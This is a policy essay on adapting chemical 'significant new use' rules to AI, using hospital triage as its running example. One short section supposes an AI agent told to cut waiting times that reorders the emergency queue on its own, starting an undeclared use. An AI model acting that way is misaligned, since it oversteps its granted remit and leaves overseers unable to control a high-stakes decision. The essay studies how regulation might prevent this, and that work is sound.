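EPA lists new uses chemical by chemical. As the essay on forever chemicals points out, the number of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying. A regulator would therefore do better to list a use once for all general-purpose models, as the EU does in Annex III.

The regulator also has to choose how broadly to describe each use. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) distinguishes a "use case" (a broad area such as hiring), a "use" (the specific problem someone wants to solve) and a "task" (what the model has to do). The useful level for a rule is the second, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A rule for all of emergency care would also cover discharge letters, and a rule for classification, the model's task in this example, would also cover sorting emails into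 folders.

To decide whether that use is significant, the regulator could adapt the four factors in the Toxic Substances Control Act.

| Factor for chemicals | Equivalent for AI | Office writing | Sorting emergency patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected volume of manufacturing and processing | How many people the outputs will affect | The readers of a few hundred letters a week | 60,000 patients a year |
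| Change in the type or form of exposure | Who bears the consequences, and whether they can spot a mistake | A colleague who reads the draft | A patient who never sees the ranking |
| Increase in the magnitude and duration of exposure | How much harm a mistake could do, and how long it would last | An apology and a second letter | Death or lasting disability |
| Expected methods of manufacturing, processing, distribution and disposal | How the organisation will set up, supervise, update and withdraw the system | Someone edits each draft before sending it | It depends on whether a nurse assesses the patient first |

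The last factor lets the regulator write a checkable rule by defining the new use as operating without a precaution, as EPA often does. The rule could require a hospital to file a notice before using a general-purpose model to help set the order of treatment, unless a nurse first records an urgency rating without seeing the model's output. A hospital that includes this step could start using the model immediately and would have to file only before dropping the step. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the times of the nurse's rating and the model's output in the patient's record.

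This wording also covers a model that only summarises the notes, because the test is whether the nurse saw the output before rating the patient.

The essay also warns that restrictions on AI systems that produce text can limit free expression, which isn't a concern with industrial chemicals. The regulator can largely avoid this by listing decisions institutions make about people rather than topics people might discuss with a chatbot. A patient could still ask about chest pain, and a novelist could still write a scene in an emergency department.

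### Who files, and what suppliers owe

The developer knows the model best but doesn't know how this hospital's nurses write their notes or how long its queues are. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, an article in Tech Policy Press argued that a developer can improve a general-purpose model but can't guarantee it will be effective and unbiased in somebody else's product.

The duty to file should fall on whoever sets the model up to influence the order in which patients are treated. A software firm that sells a product for sorting patients would file once, and its customers could rely on the result as long as they kept to the conditions. A hospital that adapts a general chatbot for this purpose would file itself. A nurse who pastes notes into a personal account would not have to file, but the hospital would have to take reasonable steps to find and stop such use.

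Developers and vendors would have duties like those of US chemical suppliers. They would have to tell business customers which uses are listed, and cut off any customer they knew had started a listed use without filing, unless the customer promised to stop.

The rules for chemicals need one change for hospitals that use a model to sort patients. A chemical customer usually has some stock left when deliveries stop, but a developer can cut off access to a model in a second, even while patients are waiting. The law should give the hospital a day or two to return to sorting patients without the model, and every hospital should have a plan for doing so.

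### What the notice would contain

The hospital's notice could adapt the contents of a chemical notice and cover:

- the model and its version, the instructions it receives, and the records it can consult;
- the decision it will influence, and the number and kinds of patients;
- what staff do before and after they see its output;
- the results of a test on the hospital's own patients;
- how the hospital will detect mistakes and how it will manage without the model.

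A chemical notice needs no new tests, but the hospital can test its model fairly easily by running it for a month without showing anyone in the department the rankings. Suppose that about 100 of the month's roughly 5,000 patients are critically ill, and the model ranks three of them too low. Its observed miss rate is 3%, but with so few critical cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5% (the 95% confidence interval). In a year with 1,200 critical patients, the model could therefore miss anywhere from about 7 to about 102 of them.

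A year-long test with the same miss rate would narrow the range to roughly 2% to 4%. Few hospitals would want to wait that long, but twelve similar hospitals could get a comparable number of patients in a month by pooling their results. The blog post on hazardous substances suggests sharing data this way, as REACH encourages companies to do in order to avoid repeating animal tests. Pooling works only if the hospitals use the same model and instructions and have similar patients.

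### How long the review takes and what happens if it is late

The US and Canada both start with a 90-day review for most new uses of chemicals. Ninety days would also be a reasonable limit for reviewing a hospital's plan to drop the nurse's independent rating. A hospital that proposed a smaller change and accepted conditions the regulator had already published might get an answer in 30 days.

The regulator also needs to know how sure it must be before approving a new use. Industry and EPA have argued about this since 2016. Engler (2026), in *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D*, told a Senate committee on behalf of an industry coalition that the line between "not likely to present" and "may present" an unreasonable risk is ambiguous. The AI regulator could reduce such disputes by publishing its standard for approval. For example, it could require strong evidence that the model misses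 no more critical patients than the hospital's nurses do.

If the regulator misses its deadline, the US rule would keep the hospital waiting, while the Canadian rule would let it start using the model. Neither rule quite fits this case. EPA has usually missed its initial deadline for new chemicals, and if an AI regulator did the same, the Canadian rule would allow untested systems to triage patients. Under the US rule, each month of delay could lead to deaths if the model is better at triage than a tired nurse.

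The law could instead set a fallback for each listed use. The hospital could use the model for a second opinion after the nurse's rating, but it could not drop the nurse's rating until the regulator had decided, however late that decision was. Patients would get some of the benefit of a good model in the meantime. The fallback carries some risk, because a nurse who expects a second opinion may take less care over the first.

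### What developers can see of how people use their models

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can see far more of how people use it than a solvent maker can with its solvent, and recent studies by OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how much.

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT covered 1.5 million consumer conversations, and the company now also publishes regular figures. For the first version of these figures, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages a month from adults' consumer accounts. Software removed identifying details, and a language model categorized each message. No researcher read the messages. OpenAI added random noise to the totals so that they would reveal almost nothing about any single message. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the figures to September 2026 but leaves out business accounts, where the hospital's requests would normally be. OpenAI's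 *Enterprise signals* covers those accounts, using a sample of more than 10 million messages that were also classified by software.

Anthropic used to study one week of use at a time but now samples conversations continuously. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted the outputs of its chat service and its Cowork agent into more than 30 types, such as explanations, reports and emails, and could identify an output in 93% of conversations. It also linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to samples of up to 20 of their sessions. A developer can therefore study particular customers' use of a model as well as total use, while limiting what its staff see.

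The published categories are too broad to show whether a hospital is using a model to sort patients. OpenAI groups health with fitness, beauty and self-care, and a request to rank arrival notes might fall into that category, into summaries or into "other". But a developer could use its classifier to look for something more specific, such as messages in which a user provides notes on emergency patients and asks for their order of priority.

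Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms if the use were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million messages come from hospitals sorting patients. A classifier that detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 950 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 9% of its flags would be right. The developer would do better to look for repeated patterns, because a novelist may write one scene in an emergency department, but only a hospital is likely to send 164 similar requests every day.

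There are also large gaps in what developers can see. Anthropic's sample includes use through its own API but not through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, as PPC Land explains. Some business customers arrange for a developer not to keep their messages. Anthropic acknowledges that its usage data doesn't cover what happens outside a session, which is why it added the survey. The developer might see the ranking but not whether a nurse had rated the patient first, which determines whether the hospital had to file under the proposed rule.

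### How a regulator would find breaches

If the hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer can't classify the hospital's requests or suspend its access. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would let the authority refuse publication of a risky model and require "hosted access", in which people use the model through an API. This would preserve some oversight of future models, but it can't recall weights that are already public. It would also prevent a hospital from using the model while keeping patients' records on its own computers, which is a good reason to download a model.

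The regulator should therefore look for breaches mainly at the hospital and use developers' logs as a supplement. Hospitals keep detailed records, have staff who can report concerns, and already receive inspections. An agency that sent its own staff to 100 emergency departments a year would need 50 years to visit 5,000. It would do better to have existing hospital inspectors check the times of the entries, or to collect those times electronically. A small firm that ranks job applicants with a downloaded model keeps fewer records and receives fewer visits, so its breaches would be much harder to find.

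### How many notices there would be

EPA received an average of 11 significant new use notices a year from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, and 192 premanufacture notices in 2024. An AI law could produce far more notices, depending on what it covers. The estimates below assume that there are about 6 million US employers, and that reviewers work 1,600 hours a year and spend 100 hours on each notice, so each can review 16 a year.

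| What the law covers | Further assumptions | Notices a year | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new use by every employer | Half of employers use AI, and each of those starts five new uses a year | 15 million | About 940,000 |
| Listed uses, with each employer filing separately | 2% of employers start one listed use a year | 120,000 | 7,500 |
| 20 listed uses, with vendors filing for their customers | 25 vendors file for each use, and 300 organisations file for systems they set up themselves | 800 | 50 |

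Only the last version is practical. Its weakest assumption is the number of vendors, since general-purpose models make it easy to start a software company. With five times as many vendors, there would be 2,800 notices and the agency would need 175 reviewers. The 445 high-impact uses in the federal inventories are another reason for caution, although that is a total, not the number agencies started in a year.

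Fees could pay for an agency of this size. EPA charges $37,000 a notice, or $6,480 for a small business, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Proposes Alerts for Emerging Chemical Uses Ahead*. At those rates, 800 notices a year would bring in between about $5 million and $30 million, depending on how many came from small businesses. If each reviewer cost $200,000 a year, including overheads, 50 of them would cost $10 million.

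The regulator could further reduce the number of notices with class-wide permissions. After reviewing the first ten systems for sorting patients, it might know enough to publish conditions under which any hospital could use a similar system after registering. EPA's practice of clearing only the firm that filed would be wasteful with thousands of similar hospitals. Each permission would have to specify the kind of patients and the required performance, because a model that sorts adults well may do badly with babies. A permission for "prioritising patients in various settings" would be too broad, which was the EU's mistake with chromium trioxide.

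### Models change, but molecules don't

Test results for a solvent remain valid because the molecule doesn't change, but the hospital's model may change next month. Even minor changes to a model can significantly affect its safety, according to the essay on forever chemicals. If every update required a new notice and developers updated their models four times a year, the 800 systems from the first year would need another 3,200 notices annually.

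Medicines and aircraft also change after approval, and their regulators treat some changes more strictly than others. Williams and colleagues describe how drug companies in the EU and UK can make minor changes with only a notification but need approval for major ones. A firm that wants to fit new wing tips to an approved aircraft must get a supplementary certificate, which covers both the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft.

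The best measure of a model change at the hospital is its effect on patients, so the permission could name the model version and require the hospital to repeat its test before switching to another. If the new version performed at least as well on the same records, the hospital would send the results to the regulator and switch. If it ranked more critical patients too low, the hospital would have to keep the old version or file again. Developers would need to keep old versions available long enough for customers to test new ones, which the law could require for listed uses. The test would also need enough records, since one with only 100 critical patients could easily miss a small decline.

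### Agents can start a use that nobody declared

A notice requires someone to know what the model will do. But a manager might give an AI agent access to a hospital's software and ask it to reduce waiting times. If the agent reordered the queue, the hospital would have started a listed use without anybody choosing to.

Such delegation is growing quickly. OpenAI reports that its agent Codex produced 64% of the text and code tokens it generated for business customers in June 2026. The agent's weekly users in recruiting departments had grown 41-fold since February. People also give agents fewer instructions, which makes it harder to work out their purpose. When people wrote a blog post or article with Anthropic's chat service or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 exchanges, while the median session in its coding agent had a single human prompt.

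The best reply is to make the notice depend on what an agent has permission to change. Giving an agent permission to change the order in which emergency patients are seen would count as the listed use, whatever the manager asked it to do. The hospital's IT department can check those permissions in the account settings, just as it checks which employees can prescribe drugs. The rule wouldn't cover an agent that influences the order indirectly, for example by emailing a nurse that a patient can wait. The requirement that nurses rate patients before seeing any AI output would help, but only if the nurses know the email came from an agent.

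### Criminals don't file notices

A hospital has a licence to protect and will usually obey the law, but someone who wants to use the same model to write ransomware will not give the regulator 90 days' notice. Significant new use rules for chemicals have the same limit, and nobody expects them to stop poisoners.

Governments address deliberate misuse of chemicals partly through suppliers. Williams and colleagues cite EU rules on ingredients for explosives, which require sellers to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. A developer could similarly check who wants access to a model's most dangerous abilities and report suspicious patterns of use. This would not work for downloaded models, where protection has to come from testing before release and from defences elsewhere, such as controls on biological materials. A new-use notice would add almost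 nothing to these measures, so a regulator shouldn't count it as a protection against crime.

### A new ability can make an old use more dangerous

Suppose the hospital never sorts patients with its model and keeps using it only for office work. A clerk regularly asks it to tidy the code in a spreadsheet. After an update, the model can also find and exploit security flaws in the hospital's network. The use hasn't changed, so nobody has to file a notice, but the risk has grown considerably.

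A model can also be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they manage risks from using their own models internally, and to report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

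A regulator could also require notice of new abilities. If a model crossed a published threshold in testing, for example by breaking into a well-defended network without help, its developer would have to notify the regulator within days. The regulator could then require safeguards for every use of the model, including office writing. US chemical law similarly requires companies to report new evidence of substantial risk, but DuPont failed to do so, which suggests that the AI regulator would need to run some of the tests itself.
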